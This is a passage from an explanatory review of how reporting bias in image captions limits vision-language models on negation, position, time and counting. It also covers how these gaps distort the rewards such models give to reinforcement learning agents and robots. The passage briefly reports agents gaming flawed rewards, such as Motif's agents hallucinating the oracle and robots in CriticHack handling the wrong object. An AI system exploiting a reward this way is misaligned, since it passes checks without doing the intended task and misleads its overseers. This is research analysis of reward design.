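CLIP does worse than chance on negation because it ignores the word "not". Three of the four captions wrongly negate an attribute the object has. If the cup is red, a model that ignores "not" picks the false caption "a cup that is not red". It gets the answer right only when it misidentifies the cup's attribute. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP's negation score was about 100 minus its score for recognising the attributes.

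### Which claim about scale survives

Kamath and colleagues also ran the tests on 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on collections of 80 million to 2 billion captioned pictures. More computing power steeply reduces such models' errors on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but it didn't reduce their errors on position or time. The error rate on negation fell very slightly and stayed near 87%. Counting improved, but at that rate the models would need several orders of magnitude more computing power to match people.

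Captions translated from other languages didn't help much either. A CLIP model trained with them scored lower than the English-only version on three tests and slightly higher on negation (15.5% versus 11.5%). Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit this content, but they don't report how often it appears in the translated captions.

The results support a fairly narrow conclusion about CLIP models trained on web captions. Within the range tested, adding parameters or more captions of the same kind doesn't teach them position or time and barely helps with negation. The paper's title, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, is broader than that. LLaVA-1.5, for example, rose from 37.6% to 61.7% on position when it grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters. The closed models do far better than CLIP, but their makers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell how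 much of the advantage comes from size and how much from captions collected for the purpose. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their curves might not hold at much larger scales.

The models' scores don't closely follow how often their training text covers a topic. Molmo's training text covers position and time about half as often as LLaVA-1.5's, yet Molmo scores higher on both. Molmo may do better on position partly because it also learns from the coordinates of objects, which a word search doesn't count.

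The training method could be as important as the captions. Like MineCLIP, CLIP learns by picking the true caption out of a batch, and "cat" and "dog" are usually enough to identify "a cat left of a dog". Kamath and colleagues point out that the model can therefore ignore "left of" even when the writer included it. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that problems with negation depend on how models compare pictures with text, as well as on the data. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence for this in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*. They found a direction in CLIP's encodings that corresponds to negation and used it to make CLIP respond to negation without retraining. CLIP had therefore learned something about "not" from its few examples, but its ordinary similarity score made little use of it.

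### Newer models

Strong models now handle simple positions almost perfectly. *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports near-perfect results for GPT-5 and larger Qwen models on What'sUp, the benchmark behind the position test. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) found that even Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 99.9% on the test's "on" and "under" pictures.

Models still make errors on harder spatial questions. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested them on true-or-false statements about computer-generated scenes, such as whether a cube would fit through a gap. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were right 76% to 86% of the time. They did worse when the flat picture was misleading, for example when a nearby cube looked wider than a distant gap that was large enough for it. When given the objects' ground coordinates and a definition of each relation,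 they were right 99% to 100% of the time. They could reason about the relations but had trouble working out the layout from the picture, which a shortage of phrases like "left of" in captions doesn't obviously explain.

Some models count much better than others. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Give the Model a Finger*, using low reasoning effort where possible. On photos of 2 to 10 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number 92.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 74.4%. On photos of 8 to 80 objects, the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was right 52% of the time. The same model correctly counted all 50 of the main test's dot patterns, which had up to 60 dots. It has clearly learned to count, so its errors on crowded photos probably have more to do with telling the objects apart than with number words missing from captions.

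Models still handle negation poorly, at least when they have to notice that something is missing without a prompt that names it. *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to describe what was missing from dangerous scenes, such as a guard on an angle grinder. GPT-5.4 named 35% of the missing objects on the reference list, Gemini 3.5 Flash 37% and Claude Opus 4.8 45%. Most of what they did name was correct. The figures depend on the list, which GPT-4o drafted and people reviewed, and a model that writes short answers will miss more of the listed objects. Size may help with negation in models that generate text. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 of them and found that performance first falls with size and then rises.

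The main evidence about time comes from video. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) found that models were far worse than people at telling whether a clip was running forwards or backwards, even for falling objects. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) then beat human performance on that benchmark by changing the video encoder and the component that passes its output to the language model. It also found that CLIP-style training makes information about time harder to pass on. Much of the weakness may therefore come from model design rather than from what captions omit. No published study appears to have rerun Kamath and colleagues' negation and time tests on 2026 models.

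### Asking for the missing content

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether people include this content when someone asks for it. They had paid workers caption the same 100 COCO pictures under four sets of instructions. Three came from existing datasets, including PixMo, which is part of Molmo's training data. The fourth asked for all four kinds of content. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind under each set of instructions:

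| Content | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

This is better evidence of reporting bias than the word counts, because the pictures stayed the same. The writers could see and describe the content, but mostly left it out until the instructions asked for it. The rise in time content from 2 to 44 somewhat overstates the effect, because some writers were following COCO's instructions not to describe what might have happened in the past or future.

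Requiring longer captions recovered only some of the missing information. When the workers had to write at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, the shares of captions that mentioned position and number roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions contained negation or mentioned time.

It is less certain whether better captions produce a better model. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect a full training set, so they trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 existing examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% for a control trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The two differ by about 19 pictures out of 507. The added examples came from a dataset of counting questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of question.

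Jiang and colleagues found a much larger effect for missing objects in their safety study. After training on 8,770 captions about missing safety features, a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 named 51% of the missing objects, up from 6%. Part of this gain may come from the model learning which items such captions usually list.

Having a model write the captions doesn't remove the omissions. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, under instructions that asked for counts and positions but not for negation or time, and those two remained rare. Number words appeared in 12.4% of the training examples, but only 6.0% passed a manual check, and Kamath and colleagues found that many of the failures were false descriptions, such as "left of" for something on the right. A model trained on such captions can learn both the omissions and the errors.

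### Judging whether a task is finished

A reward often depends on details that image captions tend to leave out, such as number, order and absence. Setting a table for four takes four plates, and a robot packing a box has to put the contents in before it closes the lid. The washing-up is done when there are no cups in the sink. If a similarity reward is insensitive to the word "no", a sink full of cups could get a high score for that last goal.

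CLIPScore, a common measure based on CLIP's similarity, does badly on text of this kind. Jiang and colleagues compared its rankings of captions about missing safety features with GPT-4o's, and the two agreed on 56.7% of pairs, where chance would give about 50%. Models that generate text can also get the order of events wrong. *ArrowGEV* (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B could find events such as a door opening, then played the videos backwards so that the door closed. The model still located the opening in the reversed videos. An agent judged by a model like this could be rewarded for undoing its own work.

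Captions seem especially likely to leave out upkeep, because its result is often that nothing has gone wrong. A designer can sometimes get around this by describing something visible, such as "an empty sink" instead of "no cups in the sink". That helps less with a repaired roof, which may look the same as one that still leaks.

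## Rewards for looking like a described end state

Many tasks end in a scene that a caption could describe, such as a kneeling robot or an open drawer. A designer can write that caption and reward the agent when a model scores its screen or camera image as a match. This avoids writing a reward by hand, but the agent learns to produce whatever the model associates with the caption. Those associations depend on which photographs people took and what they wrote under them.

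### How CLIP turns a picture into a reward

A CLIP reward is the simplest form of similarity reward. The designer encodes the goal sentence once and compares that encoding with the encoding of each new frame. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two encodings, which equals the sum of the products of their matching entries if both have length 1. In an invented example with two entries, the sentence is encoded as (0.6, 0.8). A frame at (0.8, 0.6) earns 0.96, and a frame at (1, 0) earns 0.6. Each reward depends on a single frame, whereas MineCLIP's reward used short clips.

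*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) compared prompts for tasks on an Android device and found that describing the finished state worked better than using an action verb such as "open". The study suggests that CLIP's training captions are the cause. This is plausible, since a photograph shows a state and people rarely caption one with a command. But the study didn't count verbs in captions to test this explanation.

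### Eight poses from one sentence each

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) report the best-known test of such a reward in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to take up eight poses, most of which would be hard to define in code. They described each pose in one sentence beginning "a humanoid robot" and used the first wording they tried. The agent trained for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps.

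| Pose | Rest of the sentence | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| Standing up | "standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| Splits | "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| Arms crossed | "standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |
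| One leg | "standing up on one leg" | 0% |

One member of the team judged success by watching 100 runs for each pose and estimating how long the robot held it. A run counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the steps, so a 100% success rate doesn't mean it held the pose throughout. Rocamonde and colleagues admit that this method is basic and may be biased. They also evaluated the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, so the figures reflect the best training run, not a typical one.

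Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the robot's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or even impossible in this simulator, so that failure may have nothing to do with CLIP. They attribute the failures on the two arm poses to CLIP, which may not distinguish those poses well from ordinary standing. The sentences describing the arm poses also both contain "standing up", so a robot that simply stands already matches much of the text.

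Reporting bias doesn't predict this pattern very well. The agent learned to stand, though people seldom mention that someone in a photograph is standing, and it never learned to cross its arms, though portrait captions presumably often mention crossed arms. The lotus position and the splits do fit the prediction, since anyone who photographs them is likely to name them. But nobody has counted how often captions mention each pose, and even with those counts, eight poses would be too few to establish a trend.

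Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents to kneel using rewards from four CLIP models of different sizes. The success rate was 100% with the largest model and zero with the other three. Agreement between the rewards and human labels of single frames improved smoothly with model size, but only the largest model's reward was good enough to train on. The experiment covered one pose, with two training runs per model.

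This is consistent with the finding by Kamath and colleagues that larger CLIP models got no better at position or time. Captions of people kneeling usually mention the kneeling, so a larger model has plenty of examples to learn from.

### What a baseline sentence removes

Much of a frame's encoding reflects things unrelated to the task, such as the colour of the floor and the style of the graphics. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to reduce their influence with a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. For the kneeling task, the baseline is "a humanoid robot".

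Let s, g and b be the encodings of the frame, the goal sentence and the baseline, each scaled to length 1. Draw a line L through b and g, and let proj(s) be the point on it closest to s. The reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \big\rVert^2$$

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Because s minus proj(s) is at right angles to the line, the formula splits into two parts:

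$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\, \lVert \text{proj}(s) - g \rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\, \lVert s - \text{proj}(s) \rVert^2 \,\Big]$$

The first part measures how far the frame is from the goal along the direction from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". The second measures everything else in the picture. At α = 0 both count fully, and the reward is the ordinary cosine. At α = 0.5 the second part counts a quarter as much, and at α = 1 it doesn't count at all. Because that direction may miss something relevant, Rocamonde and colleagues didn't fix α at 1, and they found that intermediate values usually worked best.

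The correction brought the kneeling reward closer to human labels, especially with the smaller models, but it didn't help with any of the three poses the agent had failed to learn. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a related reward, which subtracts the first frame of the episode from the current frame and subtracts an opposite instruction from the goal, such as closing a microwave when the goal is to open it.

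Both methods remove what the goal has in common with its baseline or opposite, but they don't change what the model has learned about the goal itself. If captioned photographs of kneeling people mostly show one way of kneeling, the direction from b to g probably points towards that way of kneeling.

### Typical and untypical ways to finish

Suppose a household robot has to hang up wet laundry, and the designer describes the goal as "laundry hung up to dry". The clothes dry equally well on a washing line and over the backs of chairs, but captioned photographs of drying laundry mostly show washing lines. The numbers here are invented. In an episode of 100 steps, every frame scores 0.20 for the first 30 steps. By then the robot has either hung everything over the chairs, which scores 0.24, or hung half of it on the line, which scores 0.28. Hanging the other half on the line takes another 30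 steps and raises the score to 0.30.

| What the robot does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Hangs everything on the line | 26.4 |
| Hangs half on the line and stops | 25.6 |
| Hangs everything over the chairs | 22.8 |

The robot that finishes the job in half the time gets the least reward, even less than the one that leaves half the clothes in a wet heap. Finishing the washing line adds only about 3% of the total reward, because a half-full line already looks like drying laundry. An imperfect learner might not detect the difference.

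The closest real test uses pictures instead of agents. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) examines automatic scores for checking whether a generated image matches its prompt. In one example, the prompt calls for a pond scene with an animal and a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The wrong image shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. A score passes if it is strictly higher for the correct image.

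| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |

A judge that overlooked the branch and did not favour typical animals would pass about half the time. CLIPScore passes much less often, so it seems to favour the typical image. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because a tie counts as a failure. If GPT-5 often gave both images the same score, it may have overlooked the detail without favouring the typical animal.

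Reporting bias could produce such a preference for typical images. People probably write "bird" under a photograph of a robin but "penguin" under one of a penguin, so a model trained on captions would match the word "bird" more closely with robins. Frequency could also explain the preference, since people photograph cats far more often than cockroaches. Roy and colleagues didn't try to separate the two explanations. Their test also differs from the laundry example, where both results are right, because the typical image in their test is always wrong.

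Asking a model to reason about the goal doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *D&A* (2026), a method for rewarding robots, uses a prompt that tells a vision-language model to define precisely what the scene would look like when the task is finished, and then score each frame by its progress towards that state. The prompt also tells the model that progress can go backwards. This should help with half-finished work. But if the definition mentions a washing line, a frame showing clothes on chairs might get a low score even if the clothes are dry.

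### Order and missing steps

A single frame contains only what is visible at that moment. If a recipe requires washing the vegetables before chopping them, the last frame may look the same whichever the agent did first. Even a perfect judge couldn't recover the order from such a frame, so this problem is separate from the fact that captions rarely mention order.

Video contains the missing information, though a model may not use it. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tests this with more than 4,000 videos from a simulated home, Minecraft and real rooms. The model has to pick the right description of each video from several options. Some sets of videos contain the same actions in a different order, such as putting a fork in the sink before or after turning on the water. Others test whether the model notices a missing step, such as turning on the microwave after putting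 a banana in it.

The team computed a CLIP score for each video by averaging the encodings of 32 frames. The average is the same whatever order the frames are in, so the score can't reflect order. CLIP still did well on many videos with several actions, because the objects were often enough to identify the right description. When only the order differed, it did barely better than always giving the most common answer.

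GPT-4o was the strongest of the three models, but its score on the order test began to fall once a video had more than four actions, and at eight actions it had dropped by about half. It also had trouble with complex actions such as heating food. Wybitul and colleagues concluded that none of the three models could yet supervise tasks with several steps. However, GPT-4o is now an old model, and it received only 16 frames per video.

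### Grading a robot's progress

Newer reward models for robots usually generate a judgment instead of measuring similarity. Some classify the task as a success or failure, and others estimate how much of it is complete. GVL, a method from Ma and colleagues, gives a general-purpose model a video's frames in shuffled order and prompts it for a completion percentage for each. Shuffling keeps the model from giving frames higher percentages just because they come later.

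In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had models grade whole videos of robots from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means the task is complete. They compared 22 models on 2,831 videos whose grades a person had checked. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, had an average error of 0.69 grades, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. The team's own 8-billion-parameter model had an average error of 0.67.

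A near miss and a complete success are only one grade apart, so errors of this size could easily make them hard to tell apart, although an average doesn't show which grades the errors affect. Most of the general-purpose models also made larger errors on the 1,000 videos from RoboArena, a project that tests robots on real tasks. GPT-5's average error on these videos was 1.03. The failures in the RoboArena videos happened naturally, while many of the failures in the other videos were created by editing successful runs.

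The team then used the grades to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 trials of each to measure the result:

| Source of the reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Lee and colleagues' model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

A better grader trained a better robot here. Across three simulated tasks, the reward model's accuracy also correlated with the trained robot's success, at 0.83. With 20 trials, though, the difference between 5% and 10% is a single success. The comparison with human rewards is also inexact, because the person answered yes or no while the models used five grades.

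### Near misses and setbacks

More recent models are good at comparing whole runs. In tests by Liang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol's final score identified the most complete run of a task in at least three quarters of cases, versus less than half by chance. That is accurate enough for choosing which recordings to keep. A reward given at every step must also fall when the robot undoes its work, and the same models were much worse at lowering their scores when that happened.

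The next table shows how well the models detected setbacks, the moments when a robot lost progress. Recall is the share of real setbacks that the model reported. Precision is the share of reported setbacks that were real. The models saw either two frames at a time or a sequence of frames from the whole video.

| Model | Two frames: recall | Two frames: precision | Sequence: recall | Sequence: precision |
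|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36% | 33% | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 26% | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 29% | 20% | 69% |

Even the best of these missed more than 60% of the setbacks. When they were given two frames, most of the setbacks they reported were false alarms, and when they were given a sequence, they rarely reported any. Liang and colleagues also criticize a common measure of progress models, the correlation between the score and the order of frames in successful videos, because a score that simply rises with time would get a perfect result whatever the video showed.

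Near misses were the hardest cases. The general-purpose models detected dropped objects fairly often, but when a robot carefully put an object in the wrong place, they reported a setback hardly more often than at other times. Robometer, a model trained for robots, did better but still detected at most half of these errors. An object resting neatly in a container looks like a finished task, and only the instruction shows that it is the wrong container. As in the laundry example, the picture is typical of success, but here the result is wrong and not just half done.

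Human evaluators penalise other faults that the models tend to miss. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward methods with human rankings of robot runs. On simple picking and placing, the methods agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. On tool use, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one of their videos, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three methods kept raising the reward. For each method, they ranked runs by total reward over all frames, so if runs differed in length, some of the disagreement may come from longer runs collecting more reward.

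Training can make such errors worse, because the agent searches for whatever scores well. Liang and colleagues cite CriticHack, a 2026 study in which robots trained against a fixed learned reward succeeded more often but also handled the wrong object more often. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that undeserved rewards harmed learning more than missing rewards did, which is one reason for methods that tolerate noisy rewards.

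None of these robot tests includes results on how models grade unusual but correct solutions. A benchmark could add pairs of successful runs, one done in the usual way and one not, filmed from the same angle. Higher grades for the usual runs would show a preference for typical results. Comparing how often captions describe each result with how often it occurs would then help show whether reporting bias caused that preference.

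### Other reasons for a wrong score

Unrealistic graphics can greatly reduce an agent's success. In Rocamonde and colleagues' kneeling task, the agent succeeded 36% of the time with the simulator's original appearance and 91% with more realistic colours and textures. The sentence describing the goal and the CLIP model stayed the same, so reporting bias about kneeling can't explain the difference. In a simple game about driving a car up a hill, their agent learned the task only after they gave the hill and the car realistic textures. Wybitul and colleagues likewise found that models did better on real videos than on simulated versions of the same tasks.

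The camera view also affects results. A fixed camera with a better view raised the success rate for kneeling from 91% to 100%. In Liang and colleagues' tests, nearly every evaluator did worse when the camera hid the decisive part of the scene, and none had a way to return "can't tell" as a result. Extra cameras helped the models that could process each view separately. Changing the view is therefore a useful check for reporting bias. If an error disappears with a better view, the first view was probably the problem, because a second camera can't correct a skewed representation of a finished task.

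Low resolution is a plausible cause of the failure with crossed arms. CLIP models usually shrink an image to a few hundred pixels across, which leaves few pixels for the hands of a small figure. Rocamonde and colleagues didn't vary the resolution, so their results can't distinguish this from poor spatial encoding, in which the model receives enough detail but doesn't represent where things are. Repeating the test with the camera close to the arms would help distinguish the two. If CLIP still couldn't tell crossed arms from hanging ones, resolution would be an unlikely cause.

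CLIP can encode spatial information poorly because captions leave out positions or because of the way it learns, so a spatial error alone doesn't show whether reporting bias caused it.

For robots, the strongest alternative explanation to reporting bias is the lack of recorded failures. Tian and colleagues point out that researchers collect mostly expert demonstrations and often filter out or withhold failures. This resembles reporting bias because the data overrepresents success, but the selection happens in the laboratory rather than in what people write.

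Lee and colleagues measured the effect of this gap. Their 4-billion-parameter starting model had an average error of 1.03 grades before any training on robot videos. Training it on RoboArena's mixed results and a larger set of successful demonstrations raised the error to 1.45, presumably because nearly all of the demonstrations had the top grade. When they added failures, made by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction, the error fell to 0.85. Much of that gain may be because the test included videos edited in the same way. The added examples made almost no difference on RoboArena's natural failures.

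## Corrections that have been tested

Adding failures changes the data that a reward model learns from. A designer can also reword the question put to the judge, give the judge facts it lacks, limit how much its reward counts, or let people decide which skills earn rewards. Researchers have tried all of these, almost always to train better agents. None of the main experiments measured reporting bias before and after the change, so any effect on it can only be inferred from how the correction works.

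### Defining "helpful"

ONI, Zheng and colleagues' NetHack system, uses a language model to label game messages as helpful or unhelpful. The prompt specifies that "helpful" means the event helps the agent solve the game, not that the message is informative to the player. Of the corrections tested here, this comes closest to addressing reporting bias. Grice pointed out that people tend to write what is informative, so a model trained on their writing could mistake an informative message for a good event. A hunger warning, for example, is useful to know about but bad for the agent.

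Zheng and colleagues did not test the effect of this sentence by removing it. Two of ONI's three variants include it in their prompts, and the third, which compares pairs of messages, does not. But the prompts also differ in their worked examples and permitted answers, so comparing the variants can't isolate its effect. The sentence may not be necessary, since Motif ranked hunger warnings near the bottom without it.

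One of the prompt's examples also undermines the definition. The prompt treats "You hear someone counting money" as extremely helpful because there is probably gold nearby, but hearing the sound gains the agent nothing, so the message is valuable only as information. The other two examples of helpful messages are a kill and a find of gold. The prompt also reserves the "helpful" label for extremely helpful messages and groups lukewarm ones with the unhelpful. A model could easily classify an ordinary meal as lukewarm, and the meal would then earn no reward.

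Changing the prompt can change the agent's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues gave ONI two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. The resulting agents behaved differently, as intended. A similarity reward that added up the encodings of the words in each goal produced two nearly identical agents, presumably because the goals contain mostly the same words. A designer can therefore correct ONI's judge with an instruction, but an instruction containing "not" may have no effect on a simple similarity reward. The comparison somewhat favours ONI, because its prompts also included worked examples relabelled to suit each goal.

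### Labels from the agent's own play

Motif's recorded games came from agents that had trained on the game's score, a frequent reward that many tasks don't have. ONI instead has a language model label messages while the agent plays, newest first, without pausing the game. Over 2 billion steps, Llama 3.1 8B labelled about 810,000 messages, or roughly 0.04% of the observations.

The three variants turn these judgments into rewards in different ways:

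| Variant | What the model judges | Reward before the count term |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | One message | 1 if labelled helpful, 0 if unhelpful or not yet labelled |
| Classification | One message | 1 if a small network predicts "helpful" with a probability above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Ranking | Two messages | A learned value, as in Motif |

The classification variant matched Motif on the game score and on two tasks that involved finding staircases deeper in the dungeon. It did worse on the oracle task, but this may not mean it played worse, because agents can complete that task by hallucinating. When agents trained on the added reward alone, classification beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. Retrieval came close to classification, and ranking brought no significant gain.

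Using the agent's own messages changes which events the model judges and makes the method practical in more games. It doesn't target reporting bias, so the model can still overrate a kill or underrate a meal. The two simpler variants also label each distinct message only once. If the model labels a meal unhelpful, the retrieval variant gives no reward for that message for the rest of training.

The network in the classification variant can generalise from labelled messages to similar ones. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels, retrieval got much worse but classification did about as well as before. If some labels are skewed, the network could extend that skew to similar messages.

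### Giving the judge missing knowledge

A model may misjudge an event because it lacks information about how the game works. In their 2024 comparison of reward methods, Klissarov and colleagues tested this by changing what the colours mean in Wordle, a word-guessing game. Under the new rules, the model's preferences correlated very poorly with the value of each position under near-optimal play. Adding hints about the rules to the prompt restored the correlation to roughly its level in ordinary Wordle.

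A designer could use the same approach for upkeep by adding to the prompt the facts that writers leave out, such as how soon the character starves. This would directly target a gap caused by reporting bias. The Wordle experiment shows that a model can use a fact from the prompt when judging progress. It doesn't show that the approach would work for upkeep, because its unusual rules are missing from text for a different reason.

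Klissarov and colleagues also tried training the judge on data from the environment. They used PaliGemma, a small open vision-language model, to reward a simulated robot arm. On one task, sweep-into, the arm succeeded only 15% of the time. PaliGemma was also bad at predicting captions for the task's images, which suggested that it interpreted the images poorly. The team therefore used GPT-4o to caption images from the task and trained PaliGemma to produce those captions.

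About 100 captioned images were enough to raise the arm's success rate significantly. PaliGemma's score improved on one of four general tests and fell only slightly on the others. The team also trained PaliGemma to control the arm directly by copying expert actions, but any significant improvement came with a severe loss of general knowledge. Training the judge therefore preserved more of its general knowledge, although Klissarov and colleagues suggest that training the model to act may be better when only task performance matters.

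The extra training is meant to help with unfamiliar images, but it could also reduce one part of reporting bias, because every selected image gets a caption, whether it shows a meal or a fight. If a designer picks images at random from an agent's play, the number of captions for each kind of event is roughly proportional to how often the agent encounters it. GPT-4o's captions may still leave out the same details that people's captions do, and the experiment didn't check for this.

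Code can compute the reward from variables such as the food level instead of from captions, so vivid wording can't raise it, though the model still chooses which variables matter. In Klissarov and colleagues' robot tests, such code depended heavily on outside help. With camera images, GPT-4o's code led to 0% success without an expert demonstration and 79% with one. With exact measurements of the robot, its code led to 5% success without background knowledge about the environment and 76% with it. Using PaliGemma's preferences instead led to 72% success without either kind of help.

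A language model may be able to judge progress in a game that it can't play well. GPT-4o chose actions poorly in every domain except the web tasks, yet smaller models could train good agents by comparing observations. Language models also predicted NetHack's next observation correctly 0% of the time. Correcting a model's mistaken estimates of how often things happen may therefore do little to improve its rewards, if its judgments of progress don't depend on those estimates.

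### Adding the environment's own reward

Mixing is the simplest way to limit a judge's influence. ONI adds its reward to the environment's own reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{environment}} + \beta\, r_{\text{model}}$$

On the oracle task, the weight β was 0.4 for the classification variant. The environment gives a reward of 50 for success, which Zheng and colleagues multiply by 10, so reaching the oracle adds as much reward as 1,250 different helpful messages, before discounting. With weights like these, an agent that can find the oracle has little reason to keep collecting messages instead.

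However, the agent has to find the oracle first. Agents trained only on the environment's reward failed completely at this task and at both staircase tasks, so early in training nearly all of the guidance comes from the language model. A larger β worked better on these tasks, while a smaller one worked better on the game score, where rewards are frequent. Mixing in the environment's reward therefore offers the least protection on tasks where the agent relies most on the language model.

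Mixing the judge's reward with the environment's reward doesn't correct reporting bias, because the judge still ranks events the same way. It helps upkeep only if the environment rewards upkeep or gives the agent enough reason to stay alive. If the added reward were potential-based, its skew wouldn't change the best policy, but ONI's reward isn't potential-based. Mixing can also create new problems, as when Motif's agents learned to hallucinate the oracle.

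### Limiting rewards for mistakes

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* tests a way to limit the damage when a vision-language model rewards something the agent hasn't done. The agent follows a written walkthrough, and a version of CLIP trained on recordings of expert play compares the agent's behaviour with the current instruction. In the original reward methods, the agent collects similarity rewards for each instruction until they total 2 and then moves on to the next, so it can earn the full amount for an instruction by only nearly doing what it says.

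To measure the harm, the study first gave agents in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge a reward for novelty and simulated walkthrough rewards with known errors. Agents always reached the exit with accurate walkthrough rewards, and also with the novelty reward alone. Faulty walkthrough rewards were worse than none: the success rate fell to 73% when near misses also earned small rewards, and to 17% when agents could earn rewards for later instructions before completing earlier ones.

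The proposed correction, called BiMI, makes two changes. It gives a single reward when the similarity reaches a high threshold, then moves to the next instruction. It also pays less for an instruction that the model reports as completed very often:

$$r = \max\left(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q] - p,\; 0\right)$$

The first term is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. About 90% of correct examples reach this threshold. The penalty p is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the model classified the instruction as complete. If it classified "climb the ladder" as complete at 60% of steps, the reward for that instruction is only 0.4, compared with 0.99 for an instruction classified as complete at 1% of steps.

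The next table gives results for agents judged on a stretch of play instead of a single frame. The scores combine success rates across subtasks, and higher is better. Minigrid is a grid world where the agent must reach objects in the right order.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
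| Similarity | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Single reward above the threshold | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| BiMI and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI clearly improved on the similarity reward in Minigrid, but its small gain in Montezuma's Revenge was within the margin of error. Combining BiMI with the novelty reward produced the best score in Montezuma's Revenge, but in Minigrid the combination was barely better than the novelty reward alone. In Crafter, every version that used the walkthrough did worse than the game's own reward. According to the study, this was partly because the fixed list of instructions left out, for example, what to do when a zombie attacks.

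The penalty for frequent completion made Crafter agents worse, including in the version judged on single frames, where the score fell from 10.7 to 8.0. The study's explanation is that survival requires repeated actions such as drinking, and the penalty reduces the reward for them. The experiment shows that the penalty hurt performance, but not that this was the reason. Still, among these corrections, this result is the most direct warning that a correction could discourage upkeep, because a penalty meant to offset false reports of success also applies when the agent really does drink.

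BiMI targets undeserved rewards in general. It could help with reporting bias if the model falsely detects dramatic events, but it can't restore a missing reward for a routine action. The threshold might make that problem worse. Suppose that 90 of 100 correct examples show events that people often describe, and the other 10 show dull events and have lower similarity scores. A threshold that accepts 90% of the examples could then reject every dull one. A separate threshold for each instruction would prevent this, but would require enough examples of each.

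The study also shows that testing a reward model only on recordings of good play can overestimate how useful it will be in training. In Crafter, about 98% of the successes that the reward model flagged in test recordings were real, yet agents trained with it did worse than agents trained without it. A learning agent visits many situations that experts avoid, and the model makes more mistakes there.

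### Letting people name the skills

In MaestroMotif, by Klissarov and colleagues, people choose the goals instead of the language model. They describe the skills that the agent should learn, and the model compares observations separately for each skill, so each one gets its own reward. The model therefore doesn't weigh a skill that people seldom write about against more exciting ones, but someone has to think to name that skill.

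The team chose five NetHack skills. The Discoverer explores a level, collects items and survives fights. The Descender looks for stairs down, the Ascender looks for stairs up, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed. A larger model writes code that decides when each skill can start and stop. Once the skills are trained, it writes another program that combines them to carry out a user's request without further training.

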